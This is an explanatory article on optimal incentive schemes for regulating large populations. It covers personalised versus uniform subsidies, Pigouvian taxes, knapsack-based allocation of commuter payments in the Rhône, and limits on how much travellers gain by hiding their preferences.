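# Optimal incentive schemes for a regulator of a large population

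## The regulator's problem

An incentive scheme is a set of payments, taxes or restrictions that an authority, the regulator, uses to try to change what people choose. Governments use such schemes where private choices harm or help others. Examples include a tax on petrol, a discount on electric cars and a toll on a crowded bridge. The theory of optimal incentives is the study of which scheme brings a population closest to what is best for society, given that people respond in their own interest and the regulator usually knows only part of what drives them. It draws on public economics and game theory and, for very large populations, on a branch of mathematics that models the distribution of players instead of each player individually.

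### People, options and payments

One simple model underlies much of this work. Javaudin, Araldo and de Palma (2023), in *Personalized Incentives with Constrained Regulator’s Budget*, set it out for commuters and car buyers. Each person i chooses one option j from a list of their own, since somebody without a car cannot drive to work. Option j is worth V(i,j) to person i, measured in money. The regulator attaches a transfer z(i,j) to it, positive for a subsidy and negative for a tax, and the person takes the option with the highest

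V(i,j) + z(i,j).

Each option also has a value to society, b(i,j). For a commuter, this might be the negative of the CO2 emitted on the trip to work. The regulator moves first, foresees what everyone will choose, and sets the transfers to maximize the sum of the b's of the chosen options, which is social welfare in its narrowest form. A person's type consists of the tastes, costs and available options that determine their V's.

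The model adds the transfer directly to the value, an assumption economists call quasi-linear utility. It implies that a commuter who finds the train $3 a day worse than driving will take it for $3 a day, whatever their salary. This keeps the arithmetic easy but leaves out the fact that $3 matters more to a poor household than to a rich one.

The regulator's problem arises because V and b can point to different options. The usual reason is an externality, a harm to others that the chooser does not pay for or a benefit to others that the chooser does not receive. Pigou gave examples in *The Economics of Welfare*: a lighthouse guides ships that pay no toll, factory smoke dirties other people's washing, and motor cars wear out public roads. A buyer and seller cannot fix this by changing their contract, because the harm falls on people outside it. Pigou therefore turned to the state, with "bounties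 and taxes" as the most obvious tools.

### Two car buyers

Javaudin and colleagues illustrate much of the subject with two people, A and B, who are each about to buy a high-emission car. A would need a discount of at least $2,000 to buy a low-emission car instead, and B would need at least $5,000. In the notation above, each minimum is the V of the car the person would otherwise buy minus the V of the low-emission car.

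A regulator that knows both figures can offer each buyer exactly what they need and spend $7,000. These payments are personalised incentives, because their size depends on who the person is as well as on what they choose. A uniform incentive is the same for everyone, so to persuade B the regulator must offer $5,000 to both and spend $10,000. With a $7,000 budget, a uniform offer would persuade only A.

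The extra $3,000 goes to A, who would have switched for less. Under the personalised scheme neither buyer gains or loses, so Javaudin and colleagues call it fair. A may disagree, because B receives more than twice as much for the same purchase.

The regulator could also get both buyers to switch from the high-emission car without paying anyone, by taxing that car heavily or banning it. In the model, a ban is an infinite tax. To compare such policies, Javaudin and colleagues add public spending to people's private losses. They prove that this total depends only on which options people end up with.

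| Policy | Public spending | Buyers' private loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised payments | $7,000 | $0 | $7,000 |
| Uniform payment of $5,000 | $10,000 | −$3,000 (a gain for A) | $7,000 |
| Tax of $5,000 on the high-emission car | $0 | $7,000 | $7,000 |
| Ban on the high-emission car | $0 | $7,000 | $7,000 |

Two people drive cars they like less in every row, so the real loss is the same, but who bears it changes from row to row. Anyone can find the cheapest policy for two buyers by hand, but with thousands of people, several options each and a fixed budget, finding it becomes a version of the knapsack problem from computer science.

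### Taxes that match the harm

Suppose a clean car spares other people $4,000 of harm. Then A should switch, since giving up $2,000 saves others $4,000, but B should not. This outcome is called the first-best, the one a regulator would choose if it knew everything and could dictate every choice.

The regulator can achieve this outcome without knowing which buyer is which. If it taxes the high-emission car at $4,000, A switches to avoid the tax, while B prefers to pay it. A tax equal to the marginal externality of a choice is a Pigouvian tax. CORE Econ's *Unit 10 Market successes and failures* calculates one for banana plantations whose pollution harms fishermen. At the efficient level of output, one more ton sells for $400, costs the plantations $295 to produce and costs the fishermen $105. A tax of $105 a ton leaves the plantations $295 a ton, so they produce 38,000 tons instead of 80,000.

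Even if a single tax rate can do this, a regulator may still have reasons to care about people's types. The harm may differ from person to person, in which case one rate is too high for some and too low for others. Taxes can also be politically difficult. *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (Araldo, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) points out that taxes and bans have met violent protest, and that fuel taxes fall hard on poor rural households, which may already spend up to 30% of their income on transport. If the regulator can only pay people, and has a limited budget, knowing their types helps it avoid paying people like A more than they would have accepted.

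### Choices that affect each other

In the car example, A's decision doesn't change B's options, and Javaudin and colleagues assume the same of the whole population. This assumption fails on a crowded road. Suppose 4,000 drivers cross a city each morning. The bypass takes 30 minutes however full it is. The road through the centre takes 10 minutes, plus one minute for every 100 cars on it. Drivers will fill the central road until 2,000 of them use it, at which point it also takes 30 minutes. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing their own choice while the others keep theirs.

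Adding or removing one car changes the central journey by only 0.6 seconds, so each driver can treat the split of traffic as fixed. Such a distribution, over a population so large that no single person can noticeably change it, is called a mean field. But each car that joins the central route delays 2,000 other drivers by 0.6 seconds, a total of 20 minutes. If only 1,000 cars used the centre, the journey there would take 20 minutes and drivers on the bypass would be no worse off than before, yet no driver acting alone has a reason to bring this about.

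A regulator that wants the better split has to predict how drivers will respond to its policy. This is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a policy and the followers then respond to it. For example, a government announces a subsidy for public transport, and drivers then decide whether to leave the car at home. *Applications of Mean Field Games in Financial Engineering and Economic Theory* (Carmona, 2020) describes the version with one leader and a very large number of followers. The leader computes the Nash equilibrium that the followers would reach under each possible contract, then offers the contract whose equilibrium it prefers. This method requires the leader to know the followers' utilities and costs, and it relies on the followers actually reaching the equilibrium.

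In Carmona's setup, followers can also refuse the contract. Each has a reservation utility, the minimum the contract must give them to be worth accepting. The leader therefore faces a participation constraint, which requires that people be no worse off under the scheme than if they refused it. For example, a household that expects to lose money on a new electricity contract will keep the old one. The personalised car payments meet the constraint exactly. A toll or a ban need not meet it, because neither requires the driver's agreement.

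When participation is voluntary and people know things the regulator does not, even the best scheme may fall short of the first-best outcome. *Popular information* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' account of that year's economics prize, explains why with an example. Erika owns a piano that Peter might buy, and neither knows how much the other values it. They should trade whenever Peter values it more. But Erika gains by asking for more than her true value and Peter by offering less than his, so some worthwhile trades don't happen. If each value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the best voluntary scheme produces a sale only when Peter's value exceeds Erika's by at least a quarter. This achieves 27/32 of the possible gain, or about 84%. Since no voluntary scheme can recover the rest, a regulator in a similar position should measure itself against the best attainable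 outcome rather than the first-best.

### What the regulator can see

How far a regulator falls short of the first-best depends largely on what it can observe, which can range from nearly everything to very little.

1. Types. The regulator knows each person's tastes, costs and options, and so it knows the $2,000 and the $5,000.
2. Past choices. It has a record of what each person chose at which payment, and infers the type from that. Buyer A now has a motive to turn down a few good offers and pass for a B.
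3. Characteristics and trial data. It knows things such as income or household size, and it has run an experiment that gave payments to some people and not to others. From this it can estimate how people of a certain kind respond, though never the exact price of one person.
4. Quantities bought. It sees how much of a product people buy, while the harm that follows from the purchase varies with the buyer and stays out of sight.
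5. Population totals. It can count the cars on a bridge without knowing who is driving or how much of a hurry they are in.
6. Noisy outcomes. It sees a result that mixes what a person did with luck, such as an electricity bill after a mild winter. Economists call the resulting problem of hidden effort moral hazard.

The eight cases follow this order. In the first, the regulator fully knows the preferences of commuters in the Rhône. The last is an epidemic in which it cannot observe how carefully people keep their distance.

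### What welfare counts

Two regulators with the same data can reach different answers because they count different things. In the earlier example of the two car buyers, suppose each high-emission car causes $4,000 of harm. A regulator that has $7,000 to spend and counts only this harm will get both buyers to switch. If it also counts what the buyers themselves lose by switching, it will get only A to switch.

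Public money may deserve its own weight, since the taxes that raise it discourage useful activity elsewhere. Araldo and colleagues define the cost to society as the externality plus β times the incentive paid, where β measures how much the regulator minds spending. With β at one half, paying B $5,000 counts as a cost of $2,500 and is worth it. With β at 1, only A's payment is worth making, and with β above 2, neither is. Weighting public money also makes the equal totals in the table differ. If each public dollar costs society $1.20, moving both buyers costs $9,000 with the uniform payment, $8,400 with personalised payments and still $7,000 with the tax or the ban.

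A regulator can also go wrong by pursuing a target that merely resembles welfare. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, study an institution that wants people to cooperate. In the simpler of their two games, players meet in pairs. A cooperator pays a cost c to give the other player a larger benefit b, and a defector gives nothing. From time to time players compare payoffs and tend to copy whoever is doing better, which favours defection. To counter this the institution spends an amount θ on each cooperator, whose payoff rises by aθ; the number a measures how efficient the reward is. Earlier research mostly looked for the cheapest reward that produces enough cooperation. Nguyen and colleagues instead maximise the players' total payoff minus the institution's spending. With i cooperators in the population, this comes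 to

i × [b − c − (1 − a)θ].

One simulation by Nguyen and colleagues has 100 players, with b = 2, c = 1 and a = 0.8, so a fifth of every reward is lost on the way. With a reward of θ, each cooperator adds 1 − 0.2θ to welfare. A reward of about 1.28 cancels the private disadvantage of cooperating. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the best reward is either close to this level or zero. It is zero when players copy one another almost at random, because rewards then hardly influence them. Raising θ further always increases cooperation, but above 5 welfare is negative no matter how many players cooperate.

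When a is above 1, the cheapest reward that meets a cooperation target may also be well below the one that maximizes welfare, because each unit spent adds more than a unit to payoffs. Punishment does worse in most settings because the institution's spending and the defector's loss both reduce welfare. Nguyen and colleagues had to make the benefit of cooperation 25 times its cost to find a case in which any punishment was worthwhile. They conclude that schemes optimized for cost or cooperation can be "markedly suboptimal or even harmful".

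Some of this depends on an unusual choice by Nguyen and colleagues, who add up welfare only while cooperators and defectors are both present. The count stops once everyone cooperates, so when a strong reward achieves this quickly, the welfare that follows is left out. This is why welfare in their model eventually falls as θ rises, even when a equals 1 and the reward wastes nothing. The loss of (1 − a)θ per cooperator does not depend on this choice, so that part of the finding is more robust. Their model also assumes that all players are alike and that every cooperator receives the same reward. They leave payments that vary by person, among other extensions, for later work.

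## Subsidies for commuters in the Rhône

Javaudin and colleagues set the first case in the Rhône, the French department that contains Lyon and its suburbs. The regulator aims only to cut the CO2 that people emit on their way to work, so social welfare counts only the CO2 saved, not reductions in noise or congestion. Each morning, the regulator can offer commuters money to travel differently, within a fixed daily budget. It knows every commuter's preferences among modes of transport, and it may not tax or ban anything.

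### The smallest sufficient payment

Without any policy, a commuter takes the option with the highest V, the default. A payment y moves them to option j if

V(j) + y ≥ V(default),

so the smallest payment that works, as for the two car buyers, is

w(j) = V(default) − V(j).

At exactly this payment, the two options are equally good, and the model assumes that people then pick the greener one. In practice, an extra cent would make them prefer it. The regulator has no reason to pay anyone for more than one option. The default already beats every other unpaid option, so the payment only has to make the subsidized option as good as the default. A second payment would only draw the commuter toward a different option.

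Since w(j) only makes up for what the commuter gives up, the regulator's total spending equals the total inconvenience it compensates.

The regulator must still decide whom to pay, and for which option. Let x(i,j) be 1 if it wants person i to choose option j and 0 if not. With a budget of Q, its problem is to

maximise the sum of b(i,j) × x(i,j),

while the sum of w(i,j) × x(i,j) stays within Q and each person gets exactly one option. Computer scientists call this the multiple-choice knapsack problem. Someone has a bag that holds a limited weight and several groups of items, and must pack one item from each group so that the contents are worth as much as possible. Here each commuter is a group, each option is an item, the payment is its weight and the CO2 saved is its value. The default weighs nothing. The problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method is sure to solve every large case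 exactly in a reasonable time.

### Filling the knapsack

Javaudin and colleagues therefore adapt a fast approximate method from operations research. It first discards options that the regulator should never pay for. If a commuter would cycle for €3 and save 6 kg of CO2, the regulator should not pay the same person €4 to take a motorcycle and save 2 kg. The method also drops intermediate options that are poor value. Suppose a commuter would take the bus for €2, saving 3 kg, or cycle for €6, saving 10 kg. The bus saves 1.5 kg per euro, but the extra €4 for cycling saves another 7 kg, or 1.75 kg per euro. A regulator willing to pay for the bus should pay for cycling instead, so the method drops the bus.

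For each remaining option, the method computes the incremental efficiency, which is the extra CO2 saved per extra euro compared with the same person's next cheaper option. It sorts these steps between options across the whole population from highest to lowest efficiency, then works down the list until the next step would exceed the budget. That step is called the split item because it separates the steps the regulator pays for from those it does not.

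In an example with three drivers and a budget of €8, driver B can switch to the bus or to a bicycle. The bicycle saves 6 kg more than the bus and requires €4 more in subsidy, so its efficiency relative to the bus is 1.5 kg per euro.

| Driver and new mode | Payment needed | CO2 saved | Incremental efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, bus | €1 | 5 kg | 5 kg per euro |
| C, bus | €4 | 12 kg | 3 kg per euro |
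| B, bus | €2 | 4 kg | 2 kg per euro |
| B, bicycle | €6 | 10 kg | 1.5 kg per euro |

The regulator pays A, then C, then B for the bus. This costs €7 and saves 21 kg. Moving B from the bus to the bicycle would raise the total to €11, which exceeds the €8 budget, so this move is the split item and €1 stays unspent.

How much better could the regulator have done? If it could buy a fraction of a step, it would put the last euro towards B's bicycle and gain 1.5 kg. No real allocation can beat one that allows fractions, so the best possible result is at most 22.5 kg. In general,

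shortfall ≤ efficiency of the split item × unspent budget.

In this example, 21 kg is the most the regulator can save. With a budget of €10, the method would still spend €7 and save 21 kg, although the regulator could save 22 kg by paying C €4 and B €6 for the bicycle, and A nothing. The shortfall is always smaller than the saving from the one step that did not fit the budget, and in a population of thousands one step hardly matters.

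The regulator can also use the sorted list to choose the budget. Wherever it stops on the list, it has the best allocation for the money spent so far. The running totals therefore give a curve of CO2 saved against budget, and each further euro saves less CO2 than the one before.

A regulator could get the same three choices by paying everyone the same rate of €0.50 for each kilogram saved. A would receive €2.50, C €6 and B €2, for a total of €10.50. The additional €3.50, compared with personalised subsidies, goes to A and C, who would have switched for less. At any lower rate B would keep driving, and at about €0.67 B would switch to the bicycle. Javaudin and colleagues prove that, for any population, a single rate set at the efficiency where the method stops leads people to the same choices as personalised subsidies.

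### One day in the Rhône

Javaudin and colleagues applied the method to French census records from 2015 to 2019 for about 222,000 households whose members live and work in the department. They treated each household as one commuter. The records give the main mode of travel (car, public transport, walking, cycling or motorcycle), and the researchers estimated how this choice depends on travel time, age, sex, occupation and the number of cars in the household. They converted the results into money using earlier research that values an hour in the car at €9.17.

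Such data explain only part of how people choose to travel, because the census does not record personal factors such as a bad knee or a liking for cycling. The simulation therefore adds a random number to the value of each mode for each commuter, and in the main results the regulator knows these numbers too. It calculates emissions by multiplying the length of the fastest route by a figure for each mode, such as 193 grams per kilometre for a car and zero for walking. Before any policy, the commuters emit 595 tons of CO2 a day.

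With a budget of €1,800, the method took about six seconds to find a policy. The policy cost €1,798.59 and got 1.57% of commuters to switch, which saved 17.9 tons a day, or 3% of the total. About three quarters of those who switched went from the car to public transport. The best possible policy could have saved at most 7 kg more, because only €1.41 was left over and the split item was worth about 5 kg per euro.

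The average payment was 52 cents, for a saving of about 5 kg. Payments can be this small because the method begins with people who hardly care which mode of transport they use. Among 222,000 commuters, a few thousand drivers would take the tram for less than a euro. Some of them may not drive in reality, because the simulation lets everyone choose a car, a bicycle or a motorcycle whether or not they own one. Javaudin and colleagues call this a strong assumption and suggest that a real regulator should use data on vehicle ownership.

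### The same cut by other means

As in the car example, a ban, a tax or a uniform subsidy could produce the same choices but change who pays. They also differ in how much the regulator has to know.

| Policy | Regulator's daily account | Commuters affected |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised payments | Spends €1,799 | 1.57%, none better or worse off |
| Ban | Spends nothing | 1.57%, who lose €1,799 between them |
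| Tax on CO2 | Collects about €116,000 | About 86%, who pay the tax |
| Tripod | Spends €3,597 | Those who switch, who gain €1,798 between them |

Under the ban, the people who would have received payments may use only the mode the regulator wants. The ban requires the same information about each person as the payments do, and drivers will probably resent it if their neighbours are still allowed to drive. One advantage is that nobody can opt out, so the ban still works if the regulator has misjudged how much someone dislikes the bus.

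The tax comes to about €200 a ton. It raises so much money because it falls on the 577 tons that people go on emitting as well as on the 18 tons they avoid. Someone who lives far from work and has no bus pays the tax without changing how they travel. Javaudin and colleagues conclude that a tax is much less acceptable than a subsidy, though this depends partly on what happens to the revenue. In their model an equal refund to everyone would change nobody's choice, because it adds the same amount to every option. Dividing the €116,000 equally would give each commuter about 52 cents a day, and anyone with lower than average emissions would get back more than they paid. The tax is also simple to run, because the regulator only has to set the right rate, and that rate hardly changes when the regulator knows less about individuals.

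Tripod is a real system, though the simulation uses a simplified version. *System-level optimization of multi-modal transportation networks for energy efficiency using personalized incentives* describes it as a smartphone app that people open before a trip. The app lists combinations of departure time, mode and route, each with a number of tokens that the traveller can later exchange for goods or services. For all users it applies one exchange rate between energy saved and tokens, so the reward for an option is

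(saving compared with the default) ÷ (token energy efficiency).

The operator updates this rate through the day using a traffic simulation, and serves travellers in the order they log in until the budget runs out. In the Rhône version, which rewards CO2 savings, Tripod needs twice the money for the same result. Half of the money spent goes to people who would have accepted less. But the operator doesn't need to know travellers' preferences, because travellers weigh the reward against those preferences themselves.

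### Offers under uncertainty

No authority knows every commuter's preferences. In *Large-Scale Allocation of Personalized Incentives*, a shorter version of the work, Javaudin, Araldo and de Palma (2022) acknowledge that the scheme is hard to apply directly because it needs precise information about these preferences. They therefore also consider a regulator that knows the part of each V that the census data explain, but not the random part.

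This regulator can't compute w, so it offers the average amount that someone like this commuter would need, given that they currently prefer the default. Let d be the value of the default minus the value of the new option, counting only the part the regulator knows. Let μ be the scale of the random part, which in the Rhône is €4.88. If the random parts follow a Gumbel distribution, the usual assumption in models of this kind, the offer is

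y = μ × (1 + e^(d/μ)) / e^(d/μ) × ln(1 + e^(d/μ)).

When the car and the bus look equally attractive for a driver in the census data, d is zero. Since this person drives, something the regulator can't see must favour the car. The formula sets the offer at €6.77, which such drivers accept 60% of the time. The offer never falls below €4.88, even where the data strongly favour the bus. When the regulator had full knowledge, the average payment was 52 cents.

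In the simulation, the regulator made 419 offers and commuters accepted 247 of them, or 59%. It saved 3.8 tons instead of 17.9 for almost the same money, so each ton cost about €470, up from about €100.

Some of this loss comes from the formula, which Javaudin and colleagues call a heuristic. A refused offer costs nothing, so the regulator can make many low offers. The driver in the example would accept 50 cents about one time in twenty, but each success would cost 50 cents instead of €6.77, and there are over 100,000 drivers to ask. The regulator could also learn from refusals, since a driver who turns down an offer of money to walk probably has a strong liking for the car. Javaudin and colleagues leave both improvements to later work. The missing 14 tons therefore overstate the value of full knowledge.

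Personalised payments beat a single rate only when the regulator's guesses are good enough. At Tripod's rate of about €200 a ton, €1,800 buys roughly 9 tons, more than twice what the poorly informed regulator achieves with personalised offers. Tripod pays only for savings compared with how each person would otherwise have travelled, so the authority does need to know that. But it can observe someone's usual mode of travel far more easily than their feelings about it.

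### How much to spend

Javaudin and colleagues chose the budget of €1,800 a day using a carbon price of €100 per ton of CO2, which an official French report from 2009 had predicted for 2030. A regulator can keep spending until the average cost per ton saved reaches €100, which takes about €1,800 a day, or stop when the next ton would cost €100, which happens at about €500 a day. They think both rules are reasonable and the choice between them is political.

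Stopping at €500 leaves the largest surplus, because each ton bought between €500 and €1,800 of spending costs from €100 up to €200 and is worth only €100. The average-cost rule lets the regulator keep spending up to €1,800, which uses up the entire gain. The payments equal what commuters give up, so that spending means €1,800 of inconvenience, while the 17.9 tons are worth €1,788 at €100 a ton. The average-cost rule suits an authority that wants the deepest cut in emissions it can defend as costing no more than it is worth.

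The price matters at least as much as the rule, and the French state has since raised its figure. The Haut-commissariat à la Stratégie et au Plan's *Avis du CS ESE sur la valeur de l'action pour le climat* (2025) gives a value of €256 a ton for 2025 and €300 for 2030, in 2023 prices. The last ton in the simulation costs about €200, so at €256 it passes the stricter test too, and €1,800 a day is too little. The ton would pass even if each euro of public money cost society €1.20.

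France Stratégie's *The new trajectory for the value of climate action* (2025) presents this figure as a planning benchmark that rises as the country's climate targets become more ambitious, and warns against reading it as a recommended tax rate. The figure indicates the most France should be willing to pay per ton of CO2 avoided to meet its targets, not the damage that a ton does. A commuter subsidy at €200 a ton is therefore worthwhile because it can replace a more expensive measure.

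### Commuters on the same roads

The knapsack method works only if one person's choice leaves everyone else's options unchanged. Otherwise the payments the regulator computed in advance would be wrong by the time people set off. Javaudin and colleagues defend this assumption on the grounds that only 1.57% of commuters switch and the share who drive falls from 57.3% to 55.8%, so roads and buses are about as full as before. Araldo and colleagues argue more generally that realistic incentive policies rarely change enough people's choices to affect congestion much.

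As a claim about what people will choose, this is plausible. It is weaker as a claim about welfare. A common formula from the US Bureau of Public Roads puts the travel time on a road at

t₀ × (1 + 0.15 × (v/w)⁴),

where t₀ is the time on an empty road, v the traffic and w the road's capacity. Take a trip of 20 minutes on an empty road, which becomes 23 minutes when the road is at capacity. If traffic falls by 2.6%, the same proportion as car commuting in the simulation, each trip gets about 18 seconds shorter. At €9.17 an hour this is worth less than 5 cents, and few people would change their mode of travel for it. But if 40,000 drivers save 18 seconds in each direction, the total is worth over €3,600 a day, twice the budget of the scheme. An effect too small to disturb the method can still exceed everything the method counts.

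Some effects also go in the other direction. Faster roads attract new drivers, and Javaudin and colleagues note that a car left at home is available to the rest of the family for short trips. They suggest alternating between their method and a model of congestion, recomputing the payments each time, and expect this to be difficult but possible.

Ghafelebashi, Razaviyayn and Dessouky (2022) include congestion in the problem from the start in *Congestion Reduction via Personalized Incentives*. Their method offers each driver a reward for taking a particular route, and the driver accepts with a probability that depends on the reward and the predicted travel time. They use these probabilities to compute the expected traffic on every stretch of road and the resulting travel times, then look for the offers that minimise total travel time within the budget. A sorted list no longer works, because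 the value of moving one driver depends on which routes the others take. The problem is so large that they split the computation into parts that could run on drivers' phones. In experiments with traffic data from the Los Angeles area, the method reduced congestion by up to 11%.

*Learning to Incentivise* (2026) uses reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, to set an incentive for each driver in a traffic simulation. The incentive makes one route count as slightly faster than the fastest alternative. The software's reward depends partly on each driver's travel time and partly on the whole network's. A toll that rises with traffic addresses the same problem without information about individual drivers.

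### Unequal pay for equal deeds

Like the two car buyers, two commuters can receive very different payments for saving the same amount of CO2. Javaudin and colleagues acknowledge that people may see this as discrimination, and might more easily accept a system like Tripod, which bases payments only on the CO2 saved.

They reply that nobody ends up better or worse off, which is why they call the scheme "fully equitable". Araldo and colleagues make a related argument that personalised payments are a form of vertical equity, which means treating people differently when their needs differ. In their view, the payments qualify because the money goes to those who need it most in order to change their behaviour.

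The weak point is the meaning of "need", because the formula for w treats all reasons for requiring a large payment alike. Someone may require one because the nearest bus stop is 3 km away, because they enjoy driving, or because they are a high earner whose time is expensive. The method is designed to cut the most CO2 per euro, so in the Rhône simulation it mostly pays people who are nearly indifferent, rather than those who find it hard to change. A rural worker with no practical alternative to the car gets nothing, and the 41% of commuters who already walk, cycle or use public transport get almost nothing.

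Real schemes make a similar choice about whom to reward. Lille Métropole's *The Ecobonus 'Change Pays' scheme is expanding* (2024) describes a programme in the Lille area, modelled on one in Rotterdam, that encourages people who drive alone at rush hour to travel another way or at another time, share a car or work from home. The programme is not aimed at people who have cycled for years.

The fairness argument for personalised payments is stronger against a tax than against a uniform subsidy. The rural worker gets no payment but loses only a share of the cost, which is less than a cent a day per commuter, while under the tax the same person pays every day. Tripod, a uniform subsidy, also leaves nobody worse off, and it pays everyone at the same rate. The argument for personalised payments over Tripod is that they cost half as much, but they give people a reason to seem more reluctant than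 they are, which is the subject of the next case.

### Budgets spread over time

Each payment in the Rhône covers one day's journey, so the regulator has to pay again the next day. Over 200 working days the scheme would cost about €360,000 and save some 3,600 tons. Javaudin and colleagues leave out possible longer-term effects. For example, a commuter who takes the bus for a year may sell the car and then no longer need the payment.

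Their method also requires sorting the whole population before paying anyone, but real travellers arrive one at a time. Online shops have the same problem with discounts. *E-Commerce Promotions Personalization via Online Multiple-Choice Knapsack with Uplift Modeling* (2021) solves the knapsack problem as customers arrive, and adjusts later offers when earlier ones have used more or less of the budget than planned. It also allows negative weights, since a good promotion can bring in more money than it costs.

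Timing matters when a subsidy pays for something that lasts. *Dynamic Incentive Allocation for City-scale Deep Decarbonization* (Sitaraman, Lechowicz and colleagues, 2025) studies payments to households that replace gas heating with a heat pump, solar panels and a battery. If the city knows what payment each household would accept, choosing which households to pay is again a knapsack problem. If it can spend only a tenth of its budget each year for ten years, it solves a new knapsack problem each year for the homes that have not yet converted. The value of converting a home falls each year, because a home converted in the first year saves carbon for ten years and one converted in the last year saves it for only one.

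Sitaraman and colleagues don't assume that the city knows what households would accept. Households would name a high price if asked, so the city instead sends each of about 1,000 households a single, randomly chosen offer, which they can only accept or reject. It groups households by the income of their area and their use of gas and electricity. For each group, it estimates which offer saves the most carbon per dollar, lowering its estimate for offers it has tried only a few times. It makes the best offer to every household in the group and, if too many accept, solves a knapsack problem to choose among them.

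The test used energy data from 3,168 homes in a small city in the northeastern United States and simulated whether each household would accept the offer. A household accepted if the payment and its lower energy bills covered the cost within a set number of years. In a version without yearly limits, where households had ten years to recover the cost, the gap between this scheme and one with full knowledge grew from 10% with a budget of $1 million to 32% with $10 million.

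Timing also affects fairness, because homes that convert early have lower bills for longer. Sitaraman and colleagues reserved a quarter of the money for low-income areas, half for middle-income areas and a quarter for high-income areas. A strict version of this rule applied the shares every year, while a relaxed version applied them only to the ten-year total. When the city had full knowledge, the choice of rule changed the carbon saved by at most 1%. When it had to learn from trial offers, the best result without any rule saved 53.5% more carbon than existing subsidies, compared with 52.6% under the relaxed rule and 40.5% under the strict rule. However, under the relaxed rule with a budget of $10 million, high-income areas received more than their share in the first year.

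## London travellers who may hide their preferences

In the Rhône example, the regulator already knew what payment each commuter needed. A real regulator might try asking people instead. Of the two car buyers discussed earlier, A would switch to a low-emission car for $2,000 and B for $5,000. If the regulator pays whatever people say they need, A can say $5,000 and collect an extra $3,000 for the same purchase. B also gains by exaggerating. Only the risk of asking for too much and getting nothing restrains them.

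### Payments that reward the truth

Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, people do best by reporting their preferences truthfully. Suppose an employer has one parking space, and three commuters value it at £5, £3 and £2 a day. The employer asks each for their value, gives the space to whoever names the highest figure and charges that person the second-highest, £3. The winner's own figure doesn't affect the price, so the first commuter gains nothing by naming £10. If they name £2.50, they lose a space worth £5 to them that would have cost £3. The second commuter could win by naming £6, but would then pay £5 for a space worth £3 to them.

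In general, the regulator picks the outcome with the highest total reported value and charges each person

(the best total the others could have without them) − (the total the others get now).

People cannot change the first term of their payoff by what they report. The rest of each person's payoff is their own value plus everyone else's, which is the total the regulator maximises. Each person therefore wants the regulator to have the right figures.

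Araldo and colleagues argue that this mechanism does not suit a regulator whose aim is to cut emissions, because it maximises the sum of people's utilities. One could add the environmental harm to that sum, as if the environment were one more participant. The mechanism would then charge each traveller for the harm their trip causes, regardless of the preferences they report, which is a Pigouvian tax. If the regulator may pay travellers but not charge them, and cycling avoids £3 of harm, the regulator would offer everyone £3 to cycle, including people who would cycle for nothing. Travellers would gain nothing by lying, because the payment would be the same for everyone. But a regulator with limited money wants personalised payments so that it can avoid paying people who would cycle anyway.

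### Inferring preferences from choices

In the October 2026 model by Araldo and colleagues, the regulator infers travellers' preferences from their choices instead of asking about them. It has a short list of traveller types, called profiles, and announces in advance what it will pay each profile for taking the greenest option, which is cycling in the London example. Before every trip, the regulator looks at the traveller's record of past offers and choices, finds the profile that makes this record most likely, and offers that profile's payment. The traveller then chooses, and the regulator adds the offer and choice to the record.

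Let a be the value of cycling to a traveller and b the combined value of the other options. The difference a − b is positive for someone who likes cycling and negative for most people. Choices also have a random part, with scale θ, so a payment of y leads to cycling with probability

p(y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b + y)/θ)).

The randomness makes the regulator's task harder. A keen cyclist sometimes takes the bus, so one bus trip proves little.

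### The best payment for each profile

The regulator minimises expected harm plus β times what it pays out, where β is again the weight on public money. Let D be the harm that cycling avoids, divided by β. This is the most the regulator would pay to turn a certain car trip into a bicycle trip. Its problem is then to choose the y that maximises

p(y) × (D − y).

A higher payment makes cycling more likely, but the regulator also pays it for trips that the person would have cycled anyway. Since the slope of p is p(1 − p)/θ, the two effects balance when

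D − y = θ / (1 − p(y)) = θ(1 + e^((a − b + y)/θ)).

Ordinary algebra can't solve this for y, which appears both inside and outside the exponential. Lambert's function can: W(x) is the number w for which w × e^w = x. Write w for the exponential in the last equation, so that y = D − θ(1 + w). Putting this y back into the exponent gives w × e^w = e^((a − b + D)/θ − 1), and therefore

y = D − θ(1 + W(e^((a − b + D)/θ − 1))).

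If the result is negative, the regulator pays nothing. With θ = £1 and D = £5, the formula gives these payments:

| a − b | Payment | Chance of cycling without it | Chance with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | £1.07 | 50% | 75% |
| −£2 | £2.44 | 12% | 61% |
| −£4 | £3.43 | 2% | 36% |

People who dislike cycling get a larger payment, although it rises by less than their reluctance does. Anyone who prefers cycling by more than about £1.39 gets nothing, so a person who likes cycling has a reason to pretend they don't.

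### What a liar gains and gives up

A traveller who pretends to be reluctant to cycle has to turn down rides they would have enjoyed. Suppose someone with a − b = 0 imitates someone with a − b = −£4 by cycling only as often as that person would. The table shows how much better off they expect to be, per trip, than if they never cycled.

| Behaviour | Offer | Chance of cycling | Expected benefit |
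|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | £1.07 | 75% | £0.80 |
| Acts reluctant, regulator not yet convinced | £1.07 | 5% | £0.05 |
| Acts reluctant, regulator convinced | £3.43 | 36% | £1.24 |
| Claims to be reluctant, then cycles as they like | £3.43 | 97% | £3.33 |

Araldo and colleagues split the effect of lying into a cost and a gain. The cost of manipulation is what the traveller loses by acting against their true preferences when given the offers an honest person would get, which is £0.80 − £0.05 = £0.75. The gain from manipulation is what the better offers add for someone who continues to act this way. Once the regulator is convinced, this gain is £1.24 − £0.05 = £1.19. The liar then makes a net gain of £0.44 on each trip, and needs about 1.7 such trips to make up for each trip spent convincing the regulator.

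The liar can gain only by changing the regulator's offers, and can change those only through the record of choices. Araldo and colleagues use this to limit the gain. Let K measure how different an honest choice and an imitated one look to the regulator. Formally, it is the largest Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two, a standard measure of how fast data can tell two probability distributions apart. After t − 1 trips, the liar's record differs from an honest one by at most (t − 1)K. A result called Pinsker's inequality turns this into a limit on how far the odds of a better offer can shift, and the limit contains a square root:

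gain on trip t ≤ R × √((t − 1)K/2).

R is the difference between what the liar earns per trip at the highest payment and at the lowest. If C is the smallest possible cost of manipulation, lying can't pay as long as

t < 1 + (2/K) × (C/R)².

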